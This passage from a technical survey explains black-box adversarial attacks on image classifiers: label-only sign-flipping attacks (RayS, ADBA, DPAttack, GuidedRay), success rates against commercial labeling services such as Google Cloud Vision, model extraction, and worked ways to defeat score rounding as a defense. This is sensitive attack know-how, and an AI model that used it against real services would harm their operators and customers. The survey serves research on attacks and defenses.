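Momentum had made almost no difference by 2,000 queries, when it had few past steps to draw on. By 10,000 queries, it had raised the success rate by 11 percentage points without surrogates and by 5 with them. But it didn't help in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, where the mean distance after 10,000 queries was 9.30 for ARS-OPT and 8.79 for Sign-OPT.

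The largest gains were in targeted attacks, where the surrogates had been least useful. These are the mean L2 distances after 20,000 queries.

| Attack | Inception-v4 | Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 19.52 | 12.75 |
| Sign-OPT | 16.28 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | 12.69 | 6.96 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 12.32 | 6.90 |
| ARS-OPT, random directions from a smaller set | 7.38 | 3.79 |

The last version draws its random directions from a 9,408-dimensional space, the same size as in QEBA. On Swin Transformer, its mean distance corresponds to a typical change of about 2.5 levels out of 255 per color value. The attacker needed only labels and an image of the target class. Surrogates, by contrast, improved ARS-OPT's result by less than 3% on either model.

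### Weaker results for L-infinity distance

All the success rates given so far for these attacks use L2 distance. Sign-OPT does much worse with an L-infinity limit and a small query budget. *GuidedRay* reports targeted tests with 5,000 queries per image. On an ImageNet network with a limit of 0.2, Sign-OPT succeeded on 6.1% of images and HopSkipJump on 35.5%. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.03, the rates were 8.0% and 51.8%.

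The targeted goal alone probably doesn't explain the gap. In Ma and colleagues' targeted L2 attacks on a vision transformer, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump had almost the same mean distance after 5,000 queries (23.8 and 23.9). Liu and colleagues write that attacks which try to recover a continuous gradient struggle when images have many pixels, particularly under L-infinity limits. They say this led researchers to attacks such as RayS, which change every color value by the same amount and search only over which values go up and which go down.

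## RayS and later attacks that search directions without a gradient

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) dropped gradient estimates. Like OPT and Sign-OPT, it looks for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest, but it changes every color value by the same amount and searches only over the signs of those changes.

### Why equal changes suit an L-infinity limit

An L-infinity limit of ε caps the largest change to any color value, so changing one value by less than ε does not allow a larger change to another. The allowed images fill a box around the original, and at its corners every value has changed by exactly ε.

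If the decision boundary is flat and each color value can change by at most ε, the best change is at a corner of the allowed box, where every value changes by +ε or −ε. Let wᵢ be the rate at which the margin rises as color value i increases. Adding δᵢ to each value raises the margin by Σ wᵢ · δᵢ. This sum is largest when each δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, and it then equals ε · Σ|wᵢ|. FGSM makes the same change but takes the signs from the true gradient.

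Real boundaries are not perfectly flat, but Chen and Gu cite earlier evidence that corners are still good places to look. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack with full access to the model, takes repeated gradient steps within the box and mostly ends at a corner.

The change with the smallest L2 distance instead alters each value in proportion to wᵢ, so a few sensitive values change a lot and the rest barely change. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, as Liu and colleagues found on average over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the L-infinity distance of this change on a 224-by-224 color image is about 3.7 times that of the best corner. An attack that does well on L2 distance can therefore do poorly under an L-infinity limit.

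### Flipping blocks of signs

With 150,528 color values there are 2^150,528 corners, so the attacker cannot try them all. RayS starts with one direction and improves it.

1. The attacker starts with a plus sign for every value, which brightens the whole image, and finds the distance at which the label changes.
2. The attacker flips the signs in one block of values and submits a single image at the best distance found so far.
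3. If the label is correct, the new direction is no better, and the attacker discards the flip.
4. If the label is wrong, the boundary is at this distance or closer, and the attacker finds it by binary search. The attacker keeps the new direction if its distance is shorter.
5. After trying every block, the attacker cuts the blocks in half and repeats the process.

The query in step 2 is the same as Sign-OPT's one-query test. Sign-OPT averages 200 results before it changes direction, while RayS acts on each result immediately.

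Suppose an image has four pixel values, which an attack changes by a, b, c and d levels on a 0–255 scale, and the model gives a wrong label once 5a + b − 4c + d reaches 99. With all signs positive, each value rises by the same distance and the sum is 3 times that distance, so the label changes at a distance of 33.

| Flip | Direction tested | Sum at the best distance so far | Label | Best distance afterward |
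|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | − − − − | −99 | correct | 33 |
| First half | − − + + | −297 | correct | 33 |
| Second half | + + − − | 297 | wrong | 11 |
| First value | − + − − | −11 | correct | 11 |
| Second value | + − − − | 77 | correct | 11 |
| Third value | + + + − | 11 | correct | 11 |
| Fourth value | + + − + | 121 | wrong | 9 |

Only two of the seven flips need a binary search. Flipping the second half helped overall but gave the fourth value the wrong sign, which the last flip corrected. The final signs match those of 5, 1, −4 and 1, and 9 is the smallest possible L-infinity distance. The closest adversarial example in L2 distance, at (11.5, 2.3, −9.2, 2.3), is 15.1 away, compared with 18 for the RayS result, but its largest change is 11.5.

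Flipping signs in blocks saves queries on real photographs because neighboring entries of the gradient tend to be similar. With enough queries, RayS ends at a direction that no single flip can improve, although there may be a better direction that differs in several signs.

### Results on ImageNet

Chen and Gu compared four label-only attacks on 1,000 photographs that a ResNet-50 network classified correctly. The attacks were untargeted, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image.

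| Attack | Success rate | Median queries | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 14.2% | 656 | 1,345 |
| Sign-OPT | 36.0% | 2,434 | 3,104 |
| HopSkipJump | 19.9% | 183 | 750 |
| RayS | 99.8% | 296 | 574 |

The query counts cover only successful attacks, so HopSkipJump's median of 183 is for the 199 images that were easiest for it to attack. Of all 1,000 images, HopSkipJump had succeeded on about 100 after 183 queries, while RayS had succeeded on about 500 after 296.

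RayS had an advantage in this test because the other three attacks were designed mainly for L2 distance. HopSkipJump does have an L-infinity version, and its 19.9% success rate here is as hard to reconcile with the results in the HopSkipJump paper as the 21.0% that Liu and colleagues measured. Chen and Gu say they used the published settings, so the reason for the low figure is unclear. In their test on CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images, HopSkipJump nearly matched RayS, at 99.7% against 99.8%. The RayS result is better supported, because two other groups later measured success rates of 98.8% and 100% for it on ResNet-50.

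An attack that succeeds after 296 queries has used only coarse blocks, because even at one query per flip, the attacker would have got no further than the ninth round, in which each block contains 588 color values.

### What adversarial training changes

Chen and Gu also ran RayS against CIFAR-10 models trained to resist adversarial examples. They allowed 40,000 queries per image and an L-infinity distance of 0.031. The table shows the share of test images that each model classified correctly under three attacks. PGD has full access to the model, Square Attack uses its scores, and RayS uses only its labels.

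| Defense | PGD, 100 steps | Square Attack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 58.2% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 55.3% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

The adversarially trained model in the first row classified 87.4% of images correctly without an attack. RayS reduced this to 54.0%, and the attacks with full access to the model reduced it to about 51%, so hiding everything except the label preserved about 3 percentage points of accuracy. Adversarial training preserved far more. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, RayS had succeeded on 99.8% of the correctly classified images with a quarter of the queries, though the comparison is rough because the ordinary model was a smaller network. Extra queries would probably not have helped much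 against the adversarially trained models, since accuracy under RayS barely changed after about 10,000 steps.

On the last three models, RayS was more effective than PGD, even though RayS uses only labels and PGD has full access to the model. Chen and Gu suggest that PGD follows a loss function that can be a poor guide to how close an image is to being misclassified, whereas RayS measures the distance to the decision boundary directly. An attacker with full access could also run RayS, so the PGD figures overstated these models' robustness.

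### SurFree's search along a circle

Attacks under an L2 limit can also work without gradient estimates. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) observe in *SurFree* that attacks such as HopSkipJump make no progress while they use queries to estimate a gradient. Their attack uses those queries to try more directions instead.

The attacker picks a random direction perpendicular to the line from the original image to the current boundary image. As in CGBA, the attacker then searches the plane spanned by the line and this direction, following a circle whose diameter runs from the original to the current image. If d is the current distance between the two images, the point on the circle at an angle θ from the line is d · cos θ from the original, so larger angles give points closer to the original.

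The attacker first tries a few angles on both sides, starting with the largest. If none gives a wrong label, the attacker drops the direction and draws another. If one does, a binary search finds the largest angle that still gives a wrong label. This search is reliable on a flat boundary, because every smaller turn to the same side also gives a wrong label. In the earlier two-pixel example, with the boundary at a first value of 3, the search would lead from (3, 3.58) directly to (3, 0), the closest boundary point. In a real image, the boundary's normal lies mostly outside a random plane, so each gain is small and the attacker needs many planes. SurFree draws its random directions mostly from smooth, low-frequency patterns to make larger gains more likely.

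Liu and colleagues tested SurFree on ResNet-50 with an L2 limit of 5, which allows a typical change of about three levels per color value. SurFree succeeded on 26.0% of images within 1,000 queries and 52.0% within 5,000, while HopSkipJump succeeded on only 9.5% and 10.0%. This comparison is doubtful because the distances reported in HopSkipJump's own paper imply much higher success rates. Liu and colleagues had tuned HopSkipJump's number of probes for very small query budgets, which may have hurt it at larger ones.

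### ADBA and comparisons without exact distances

*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) reports that RayS still needs about 10 queries for each binary search. The same group, which later developed TtBA, points out that an attacker can tell which of two directions is better without knowing either distance exactly.

ADBA flips two neighboring blocks separately and tests both new directions at the best distance so far. If neither gives a wrong label, the attacker drops both. If only one does, the attacker keeps it. If both do, the attacker adjusts the trial distance by repeated halving until only one direction gives a wrong label, and that distance becomes the new best.

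Suppose the best distance is 33 and the boundary lies at 20 in one direction and 26 in the other. Both labels are wrong at 33 and both are correct at 16.5. At 24.75 only the first direction's label is wrong, so the comparison ends after six queries. The attacker now uses 24.75 as the best distance, although the true distance in that direction is 20.

The choice of trial distance determines how many queries a comparison takes. If a is the probability that the boundary in a given direction is closer than the trial distance, and the two directions are independent, one trial separates them with probability

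2a(1 − a)

This probability is largest at a = ½, where it equals ½, so the attacker needs two trials on average, or four queries. A variant called ADBA-md therefore places each trial at the median of a distribution that Wang and colleagues fitted to measured boundary distances. The four-query prediction assumes that the two directions are independent, which is not really true when they differ in only two blocks, but the measured results were close to it. Across six ImageNet models, ADBA-md needed 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison, compared with 4.3 to 4.8 for plain halving.

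The reduction in queries compared with RayS is smaller than the difference between 4 and 10 suggests, because RayS runs a binary search only for flips that pass its first test. The fairest comparison is Wang and colleagues' test on ResNet-50, which used the same images, perturbation limit and query limit for both attacks. With an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and 10,000 queries, RayS succeeded on 98.8% of images with an average of 1,244 queries, and ADBA-md succeeded on 99.3% with an average of 686. The median was 721 for RayS and 273 for ADBA-md. RayS's own paper reported a much lower median of 296, possibly because Wang and colleagues used newer network weights, so ADBA-md's 273 should not be compared with that 296.

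### DPAttack and a theory of sign flipping

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced DPAttack along with an analysis of why sign flipping works. On a flat boundary, the best corner is given by the signs of the gradient, so each successful flip should bring the attacker's signs closer to the gradient's. They first consider choosing corners at random. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 color values, by their bound, an attacker would need about 15 trillion random corners for an even chance of finding one whose cosine with the gradient is at least 0.1. The bound is very loose. A normal approximation gives about 47 million, which is still far beyond any practical query budget.

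Flipping blocks does better. Liu and colleagues show that the number of matching signs minus the number of mismatched signs at the end is at least

(Σ|wᵢ| / G) · (1 − ϖ)

where G is an upper limit on the size of the gradient's entries and ϖ adds up the losses from choosing worse blocks than the best available. With bell-curve gradients and no losses, about 59% of the signs on an ImageNet picture would match, compared with 50% for random signs. The result assumes that the losses are small and doesn't say how many queries this takes. It explains why flipping can approach FGSM, but it doesn't predict how fast.

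An attack can often succeed with the correct signs for only some of the gradient's entries. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a score-based attack had success rates above 70% when it got the signs right for the largest 20% to 30% of entries.

The first of DPAttack's two main changes to ADBA is a better starting direction, which the attacker computes without any queries. The attacker splits the photograph into small squares, measures how strongly each spatial frequency varies from square to square, and creates noise with the same mix of frequencies. The signs of that noise become the starting direction. On ResNet-50, the decision boundary was at an average L-infinity distance of 0.078 in these directions, compared with 0.518 for RayS's uniform brightening. A typical attack therefore starts not far outside the limit of 0.05.

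The rationale for this noise is that networks should be most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary photographs. On a vision transformer, Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two for brightness (0.81) and for both color channels (0.93 and 0.88). On ResNet-50, the correlation was strong for color but only 0.03 for brightness, the channel to which the models were most sensitive. The short starting distances therefore support the method better than this rationale does.

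DPAttack's second change is to build blocks from whole runs of equal signs, because halving the image at fixed places would cut through the starting pattern. This leaves roughly 6,000 to 20,000 units instead of 150,528 values. On the vision transformer with 500 queries, the new starting pattern alone raised the success rate from 75.5% to 77.0%. Adding the new blocks raised it to 85.5%.

Liu and colleagues tested DPAttack on 200 images with the same ResNet-50 network and a limit of 0.05. The table shows untargeted success rates.

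| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

The DPAttack row is for the version that uses about 15 queries to choose the size of its squares during the attack. Another version uses the size that worked best in the tests, which a real attacker would not know beforehand. All three attacks in the table were designed for L-infinity limits and used no surrogate model, so the comparison is fair. The gap between DPAttack and ADBA is clear at 50 and 100 queries, but with 200 images the differences from 500 queries on could be due to chance. Every attack succeeded on every image within 5,000 queries, so the medians are also comparable, at 263 queries for RayS, 102 for ADBA and 39 for DPAttack.

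Attacking a large CLIP model took more queries. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions, DPAttack succeeded on 50.0% of images within 100 queries and 78.5% within 1,000, compared with 20.5% and 61.0% for ADBA.

Better search has helped much less against adversarial training. On an adversarially trained ImageNet model, with a limit of 0.05 and 1,000 queries, RayS succeeded on 44.5% of images, ADBA on 45.0% and DPAttack on 48.5%. With 200 images, these rates are too close to rank the attacks. The model's training covered changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.031, and at a limit of 0.03 DPAttack succeeded on only 27.0%.

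### Commercial services

Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labeling services, using random ImageNet photographs and only the top label. They compared DPAttack only with ADBA because of the cost of the calls.

| Service | ADBA, limit 0.05 | DPAttack, limit 0.05 | DPAttack, median queries | ADBA, limit 0.1 | DPAttack, limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 100% | 23 | 99% | 100% |
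| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 100% | 21 | 68% | 100% |
| Tencent | 33% | 75% | 23 | 56% | 97% |
| Baidu | 65% | 90% | 21 | 80% | 99% |

These are the strongest label-only results on commercial services so far. Such short attacks also give an operator little time to notice a suspicious sequence of queries. The surrogate-based attack described earlier needed fewer queries on Google Cloud Vision, but it relied on 20 surrogate models, while DPAttack uses none.

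As with the surrogate-based attack, some of the new top labels may be near-synonyms of the old ones, so the success rates probably overstate the harm. ADBA's successful attacks took only 26 to 28 queries on average on three of the four services at the 0.05 limit. The query budget in those tests was probably small, so ADBA might have closed much of the gap with more queries.

### GuidedRay and targeted attacks

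RayS and its successors work much less well when the attacker must produce one chosen class. Brightening an image enough usually produces some wrong label, but seldom a specific one such as "bus". *GuidedRay*, published in September 2026, reports that RayS failed in all 1,000 targeted attacks on an ImageNet network. Even with 10,000 queries, RayS found no direction that reached the target class at any distance.

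GuidedRay uses a picture of the target class, here a bus, to look for a starting direction. The attacker randomly rotates, crops or recolors the bus picture, or adds noise to it, and then subtracts the cat photograph. The signs of the differences give a direction. The attacker uses one query to test the point in this direction that is as far from the cat photograph, in L2 distance, as the altered bus picture is. If the model answers "bus", the attacker finds the boundary by binary search and continues with RayS's block flips. If not, the attacker alters the bus picture differently and tries again.

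A direction from a picture of the target class is far more likely to reach that class than one from an unrelated picture (10.1% versus 0.5% on ImageNet). The paper reports that the one-query test accepted 47.2% of the directions from target-class pictures. This is hard to reconcile with the 10.1%, since every direction that passes the test reaches the class.

The table shows targeted success rates on 1,000 images per dataset. Bounce is a 2024 attack that, like HopSkipJump, estimates the normal to the boundary.

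| Attack | CIFAR-10, limit 0.03, 500 queries | CIFAR-10, limit 0.03, 5,000 queries | ImageNet, limit 0.2, 500 queries | ImageNet, limit 0.2, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 3.5% | 51.8% | 15.0% | 35.5% |
| Bounce | 3.7% | 69.5% | 12.8% | 29.0% |
| RayS | 5.2% | 38.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GuidedRay | 14.4% | 81.0% | 17.1% | 40.2% |

HopSkipJump, Bounce and GuidedRay all received the same picture of the target class, so the comparison among them is fair in that respect, but RayS received no picture. When RayS was given a starting direction from the same picture on CIFAR-100, it improved only modestly and stayed far behind GuidedRay. Most of GuidedRay's advantage over RayS therefore came from trying many altered versions of the picture.

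The ImageNet limit of 0.2 is four times the limit in the untargeted tests above and lets each color value change by up to 51 levels, which people can easily see. These results therefore don't show that an attacker with 5,000 queries can produce a chosen label through a change that is hard to notice.

Finding a starting direction remains the main obstacle in targeted attacks. With one picture of the target class, GuidedRay found a usable direction for only 42.0% of the ImageNet images within 10,000 queries, and the whole attack succeeded on 40.2% within 5,000. With 30 pictures, it succeeded on 77.4% within 5,000 queries, though the other attacks in the paper had no extra pictures. In untargeted attacks, where a start is easy to find, GuidedRay and RayS were almost equal. With a limit of 0.03 on ImageNet, they succeeded on 93.9% and 93.4% of images within 5,000 queries.

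Adversarial training again affected success rates much more than the choice of attack did. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, GuidedRay's targeted success rate after 5,000 queries was 5.7%, compared with 81.0% on the ordinary model. No other attack tested on the adversarially trained model exceeded 1.3%.

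## Rounded confidence scores

Rounding is a milder restriction than hiding the scores. A customer who sees "tiger cat 0.64" still learns roughly how confident the model is, but an attacker loses the later digits, where the effect of a small change to the image would appear. Researchers have tested rounding mainly against attackers who want to copy a model, and much less against those who want it to misclassify an image. The two goals are connected, because an attacker can use a copied model as the surrogate in a transfer attack.

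### Copying a model from its scores

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied models through commercial prediction services. BigML's scores had five decimal places, and Amazon's had 16 significant digits.

Their main attack turns each score into an equation. In a logistic regression, a simple model with two classes, the score p for an input x satisfies

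ln(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + β

where w holds one weight for each of the d features and β is a constant. The attacker knows x and p, so d + 1 answers are enough to solve for all d + 1 unknowns. Rounding adds an error to the left side. A score of 0.6364 gives 0.560 there, but 0.64 gives 0.575 and 0.6 gives 0.405.

Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on softmax regressions, which extend logistic regression to more than two classes. Rounding confidence scores to four or five decimals had no effect on model extraction, so BigML's rounding to five decimals gave such models no protection. Rounding to two or three decimals made the extracted copies less accurate, but they were still far more accurate than copies made from labels alone.

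The effect on decision trees was more varied. A tree sends each input through a series of tests to an endpoint, or leaf, which has a label and a score. If no two leaves share a score, the score identifies the leaf, and the attacker can work out the tests by changing one feature at a time. Rounding can give two leaves the same score and hide the test that separates them. On four of six classification trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack. On the other two, the attack worked as well as before until scores were rounded to two decimals. Regression trees predict a number, such as a price, which already identifies the leaf, so rounding their confidence scores had no effect.

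The same paper measured how much harder copying becomes when the service returns only labels. The table gives the average number of queries and how often the copy agreed with the original.

| Model | With scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 queries, 100% | 827 queries, over 99% |
| Softmax regression | 260 queries, 100% | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% |
| Neural network with 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% | 108,200 queries, 99.2% |

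Returning only labels multiplied the number of queries by 20 to 100. The models were small, and even the highest query count is within reach of a determined attacker.

*ES Attack* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2020) tested rounding on deeper networks. The attacker has no suitable photographs and starts with random noise images. It trains a copy on the victim's scores for these images, uses the copy to create more informative images, and repeats the process. Rounding to two decimals reduced the copy's accuracy by less than one percentage point on three datasets. On MNIST, the copy's accuracy rose from 92.0% to 96.7%, possibly because training runs vary.

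The tests of coarser rounding covered only MNIST and KMNIST, a similar set of Japanese characters. Rounding to one decimal weakened the attack. Rounding to no decimals turns every score into 0 or 1, which is almost the same as returning only a label, but the copied models still classified more than 80% of the test images correctly.

Adversarial examples that Yuan and colleagues built on the copies also fooled the original models 92% to 100% of the time, though these copies were made from unrounded scores. Copying took about 120 million queries for each of the simpler datasets and 750 million for CIFAR-10, so an attacker who wants to alter only a few images would do better to attack the service directly.

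Cryptographers have gone further and tried to recover a network's weights. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) showed how to do this from labels alone, by finding the places where the decision boundary bends because a neuron switches on or off. The researchers applied the method to a CIFAR-10 network with 935,370 parameters, but for parts of the test they read the network's internal values instead of querying it. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) carried out the whole attack through queries, on trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The copies gave the same label as the original on more than 98% of random inputs. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang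 and colleagues, 2026) recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, with about 2.1 billion queries. These attacks need very precise inputs, which a service that accepts only ordinary image files would not allow.

Rounded outputs stopped an older weight-recovery attack until three MIT students, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, adapted it. Their paper, *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, reports that the original attack, which measures minute differences in the output, failed completely with a rounding step of 2⁻³¹. Their version moves the input much farther and counts how many rounding steps the output crosses. On six very small networks, it succeeded five times with a step of about 0.000008 and once with a step of 0.00003. But it also worked on one network with two hidden layers at a step of 0.008, so it is unclear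 how coarse the rounding has to be to stop the attack. Their bar for success was also low, since a copy could be off by almost half the average size of the output.

### Why a small probe shows no change

A service that rounds scores to two decimals shows a cat photograph's lynx score of 0.2341 as 0.23. If an attacker who wants the label "lynx" adds noise that raises the score by 0.0003, the new score of 0.2344 also appears as 0.23.

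Every score between 0.225 and 0.235 appears as 0.23. Within this range, an NES gradient estimate would typically be exactly zero, and SimBA, which keeps only changes that improve the displayed score, would discard nearly all useful ones. If the score is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, a change of 0.0003 has only a 3% chance of altering the displayed value.

Few studies seem to have directly tested misclassification attacks at different score precisions. Aithal and Li (2021) did so in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, a study of noisy scores. They reduced the outputs of MNIST and CIFAR-10 models from 32 bits to 8, 4 and 2 bits and ran targeted attacks with ZOO and AutoZOOM, which estimate gradients from scores. Success rates did not fall in any test, and AutoZOOM succeeded on 99.89% of CIFAR-10 images at every precision.

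This result is surprising, because 2-bit output has only four possible values. Aithal and Li do not say how they spaced these values, but even spacing from 0 to 1 would put them 0.33 apart. In the same paper, a small probe changed the CIFAR-10 model's scores by an average of 0.0002, so at that spacing it would have changed the rounded score about once in 1,700 tries.

Their explanation doesn't resolve the problem either. They write that coarse rounding stops attacks that use only the target class's score, since the measured difference is often zero. They argue that it doesn't stop attacks that compare this score with the highest score among the other classes, as ZOO and AutoZOOM do. But if neither displayed score changes, the comparison doesn't change. Their proof gives the rounding error the wrong sign, and with the correct sign the measured difference is zero here too. The experiment is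 therefore weak evidence that unmodified score-based attacks survive rounding.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can adapt in at least three ways. The figures below are calculations, not measured success rates, and they assume the score changes steadily over the length of a probe.

### Larger probes

The simplest adaptation is to use stronger noise. The attacker enlarges the pattern that NES adds and subtracts until the displayed scores differ reliably.

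| Probe length | True scores | Displayed scores | True difference | Displayed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2344 and 0.2338 | 0.23 and 0.23 | 0.0006 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.2371 and 0.2311 | 0.24 and 0.23 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.2431 and 0.2251 | 0.24 and 0.23 | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.2641 and 0.2041 | 0.26 and 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The displayed difference is off by at most 0.01, so longer probes have a smaller relative error. Only the final image has to look like the original photograph, so the probes can look different from it.

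The model's behavior limits how long a probe can usefully be. If the original noise changes each color value by about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, a probe 100 times as long changes it by about 0.1, or about 25 levels out of 255. Over that distance the score may curve or even fall again, so the measured slope may be a poor estimate of the slope at the photograph.

### Averaging over random perturbations

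If the probes must stay small, the attacker can add a second, stronger noise pattern to both images in a comparison. This pattern should move the scores by about one rounding step, so that each comparison falls at a different point on a plateau. Engineers use the same technique, called dithering, to measure signals more finely than their instruments can display.

Suppose the two images differ by 0.0003 in their true scores, and the attacker compares them under 1,000 different patterns. The edge of a plateau falls between the two scores in about 3% of the comparisons, so about 30 pairs show a difference of 0.01 and the other 970 show none. The average is 0.0003, the true difference, even though the rounding step is 33 times larger.

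Spending 2,000 queries on one direction would be wasteful. The attacker can instead compare each direction once and let the errors average out over many directions. To see what this costs, let q be the rounding step, D the true difference in one comparison, and s the typical (root-mean-square) size of D. If s is well below q, a displayed difference is almost always 0 or ±q, and it is nonzero with probability |D|/q. Its mean square is then about 0.8 · q · s, compared with s² for exact scores. By the cosine calculation used earlier for labels, the attacker needs about

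0.8 · q / s

times as many probes as with exact scores. The table applies this calculation, with a correction where s is larger than q.

| Decimals shown | Typical difference 0.0003 | Typical difference 0.003 | Typical difference 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.02 times | 1.00 times | 1.00 times |
| 3 | 2.7 times | 1.02 times | 1.00 times |
| 2 | 27 times | 2.7 times | 1.02 times |
| 1 | 270 times | 27 times | 2.7 times |

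Making the probes ten times as long helps the attacker as much as one more decimal place in the score would. When scores are rounded to two decimals, an attacker whose probes move the score by 0.003 needs less than three times as many queries as with unrounded scores.

### The edge of a plateau as a boundary

The third method works with very small probes and needs far fewer of them than averaging does. The displayed lynx score switches from 0.23 to 0.24 where the true score is 0.235. All images with that true score form a surface, and the displayed score reveals which side of it an image is on. The attacker can therefore treat this surface like a decision boundary and use the label-only gradient estimator from HopSkipJump.

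The attacker first needs a nearby image whose rounded score is 0.24. The photograph's true score is 0.0009 below the switching point, so a probe three times as long as the original is enough if it points in a useful direction. A binary search between the two images then finds the switching point. Even if their true scores are 0.01 apart, nine halvings narrow the gap to 0.00002.

Small probes now show whether the score rose or fell. If four of them change the score by +0.0003, −0.0002, +0.0001 and −0.0004, the service displays 0.24, 0.23, 0.24 and 0.23. The estimator counts each 0.24 as +1 and each 0.23 as −1 to approximate the direction of the lynx score's gradient.

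As calculated for HopSkipJump, an attacker using signs needs about 1.57 times as many probes as one using exact scores, regardless of the size of the rounding step. With scores rounded to two decimals and differences of 0.0003, the attacker needs 1.57 times as many probes plus a short search, compared with 27 times as many for averaging. The attacker has to repeat the search for each new gradient estimate, but this adds relatively little if an estimate uses 100 probes or more.

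Rounded scores are also much more useful to the attacker here than a label. With label-only output, the attacker must find a misclassified image before searching for a boundary. Two-decimal output adds a boundary at every 0.01 of the lynx score, and the nearest is very close to the original photograph.

An operator could make the switching points unpredictable or return scores that point the attacker in the wrong direction, as *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes. The next section covers such defenses, which alter the scores rather than just round them.

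### Confident models and scores that round to zero

All three methods need to reach a plateau edge, and a confident model may not have one near the original image. When the logit of a class with score p rises slightly, the score rises by about p · (1 − p) times as much. At a score of 0.2341, this factor is 0.18, so the probe in the example must have raised the lynx logit by about 0.0017. If the lynx score were 0.0001, the same rise in the logit would increase it by only 0.00000017.

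The plateau is also much wider, measured in logits, when the score is near zero. Two-decimal output shows 0.00 for every score below 0.005. The lynx logit has to rise by only 0.005 to change the display when the score is 0.2341, but by 3.9 when the score is 0.0001. No probe of ordinary length raises the logit that much, and averaging also fails unless the added noise is strong enough to lift the score past 0.005.

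The distilled network described earlier is an extreme case. Its logits for the cat photograph were 80 for tiger cat and 60 for lynx, so the rounded scores would be 1.00 and 0.00. They would not change until the gap between the logits had shrunk from 20 to about 5.3. For almost three quarters of the way to the decision boundary, the attacker would learn no more from the scores than from the label.

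Aithal and Li's measurements suggest that ordinary models have wide plateaus too. On their CIFAR-10 model, the average change of 0.0002 came from a minority of probes, and the median change was 0.00000003. On Inception-v3, the average score outside the top class was 0.0003, which would round to 0.00 at two decimals.

For a model with many classes, rounding scores to two decimal places works much like top-k output. Scores sum to one, so at most 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes can reach the 0.005 needed for a nonzero rounded score, and usually far fewer do. An attacker targeting a randomly chosen class would normally see 0.00 for it and have to start from a picture of that class. In Ilyas and colleagues' top-k tests, starting this way roughly quadrupled the number of queries, even though the scores were unrounded.

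The plateaus become narrow again near the decision boundary. When only two classes are likely there, both have scores close to 0.5, and small changes to the image change these scores much more than they would farther from the boundary. An attacker who starts from a misclassified image, as label-only attackers do, can use the rounded scores once the image is close enough to the boundary.

Rounding to a fixed number of significant digits does not round small scores to zero. A service that returned two significant digits would distinguish 0.00010 from 0.00011, both of which appear as 0.00 when rounded to two decimal places. An operator who rounds for security would have to limit decimal places or group all small scores together.

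### Which attackers face higher costs

Rounding most hinders an attacker who runs an existing score-based attack with its usual small probes. The attack may stall on the first image, and repeating queries at the same point won't help because the service returns the same rounded number each time. This protection disappears once the attacker changes the probes or searches for a point where the rounded score changes.

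Rounding has a more lasting effect on targeted attacks, especially when the model is confident or has many classes. Attackers can't see the target class's score at the original image, so they lose the main advantage of a score-based attack. At most, rounding pushes them toward label-only methods, provided that the service still identifies the top class. This can greatly increase the number of queries a targeted attack needs, since label-only methods still take thousands to produce a chosen class with a small change to the image.

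The increase is much smaller for untargeted attackers. DPAttack, which uses no scores, nearly always succeeded within 1,000 queries on an ordinary ImageNet network, so rounding cannot make them use many more queries than that. Rounding adds no queries for attackers who already use only labels, or for those who build adversarial examples on surrogate models and use the service only to check the label.

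## Altered scores and noisy labels

Instead of rounding scores, an operator can change them to mislead an attacker, or add noise so that even the label is sometimes wrong. An attacker can avoid being misled by altered scores by ignoring them, but noisy labels affect every attack that queries the service. They also cause errors for ordinary customers.

### Scores that point the wrong way

An untargeted score-based attack tries to reduce the top class's lead, which is its logit minus the second-highest logit. The cat photograph has a lead of 1. An attacker who doesn't see the logits can still calculate the lead, because it equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two highest scores. Square Attack changes a random square of the image, keeps the change if the lead shrinks, and succeeds when another class has the highest score.

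*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents a defense (AAA) that exploits this rule. For each query, the service takes these steps.

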